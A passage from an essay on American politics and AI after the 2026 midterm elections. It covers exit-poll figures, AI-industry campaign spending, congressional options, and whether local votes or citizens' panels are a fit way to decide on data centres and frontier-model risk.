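The Democrats won both houses of Congress on the same day and take control in January 2027. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In June, only 6% had ranked AI among their top two issues. Both figures can be true because a voter can have many major factors but only two top issues. The publication Transformer judged that AI decided few races outside some local contests. Ruddock likewise warns that statewide victories rarely depend on one issue, and lists grocery prices and corruption among voters' other concerns.

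Money from the AI industry had little visible effect on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent millions on races in several states and gained little. Members of Congress who feared that spending now have less reason to.

A Democratic majority can hold hearings, demand documents and refuse to pass a law that overrides the states' AI rules. Senator Ed Markey has predicted many subpoenas for technology executives. To impose new duties on AI companies, the majority would need President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses, and Trump has resisted slowing AI because he fears losing ground to China. Legislation on electricity bills looks easier to pass than a compulsory waiting period, since he has already asked companies for a voluntary pledge on those bills. Still, 54% of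 Republicans think AI is moving too fast, so a narrow safety bill might attract some of their representatives.

### Consent and its limits

The best argument for asking the public is that people should have a say in the dangers they have to live with. Mahoney traces the data centre revolt partly to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from Elon Musk's xAI site and the lack of public oversight. Environmental campaigners there and elsewhere want cleaner air and a say in whether a plant is built at all. The same complaint about the lack of a public say applies to AI companies, which set their own risk tolerance.

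But the voters often know little about what they are judging. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) found that many people were unsure about data centres or unfamiliar with them, even as opinion became more negative. People also react strongly to vivid or dreaded dangers. The LessWrong post notes that power lines poll nearly as badly as coal plants, although everyone needs electricity and the post considers the lines almost harmless. A frightening video of a rogue agent could similarly push the public towards a bad rule, and an impressive cure could make people careless.

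A citizens' panel can remedy its members' ignorance with a few weekends of study, but it is harder to represent people who are absent. Residents voting on a data centre weigh its noise and water use, but most of the people who would use its computing live elsewhere. An American law that slowed AI would also affect patients and workers in countries where most people are hopeful about it, and an American decision to race ahead would expose those same people to the danger. Future generations, who also can't vote, would lose the most from extinction.

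Companies don't represent those people any better, so none of this is a reason to leave the decision to them. But it does affect which questions suit a local vote. A town can reasonably decide whether to have a data centre and what the owner must pay; Oregon, for example, now makes large facilities cover their share of grid costs. How much risk to accept from a frontier model concerns people far beyond any town, so a national panel would be a better place to start, preferably with members from other countries. A legislature would then have to vote on the panel's answer, because 100 randomly chosen people have no authority to bind everyone else.
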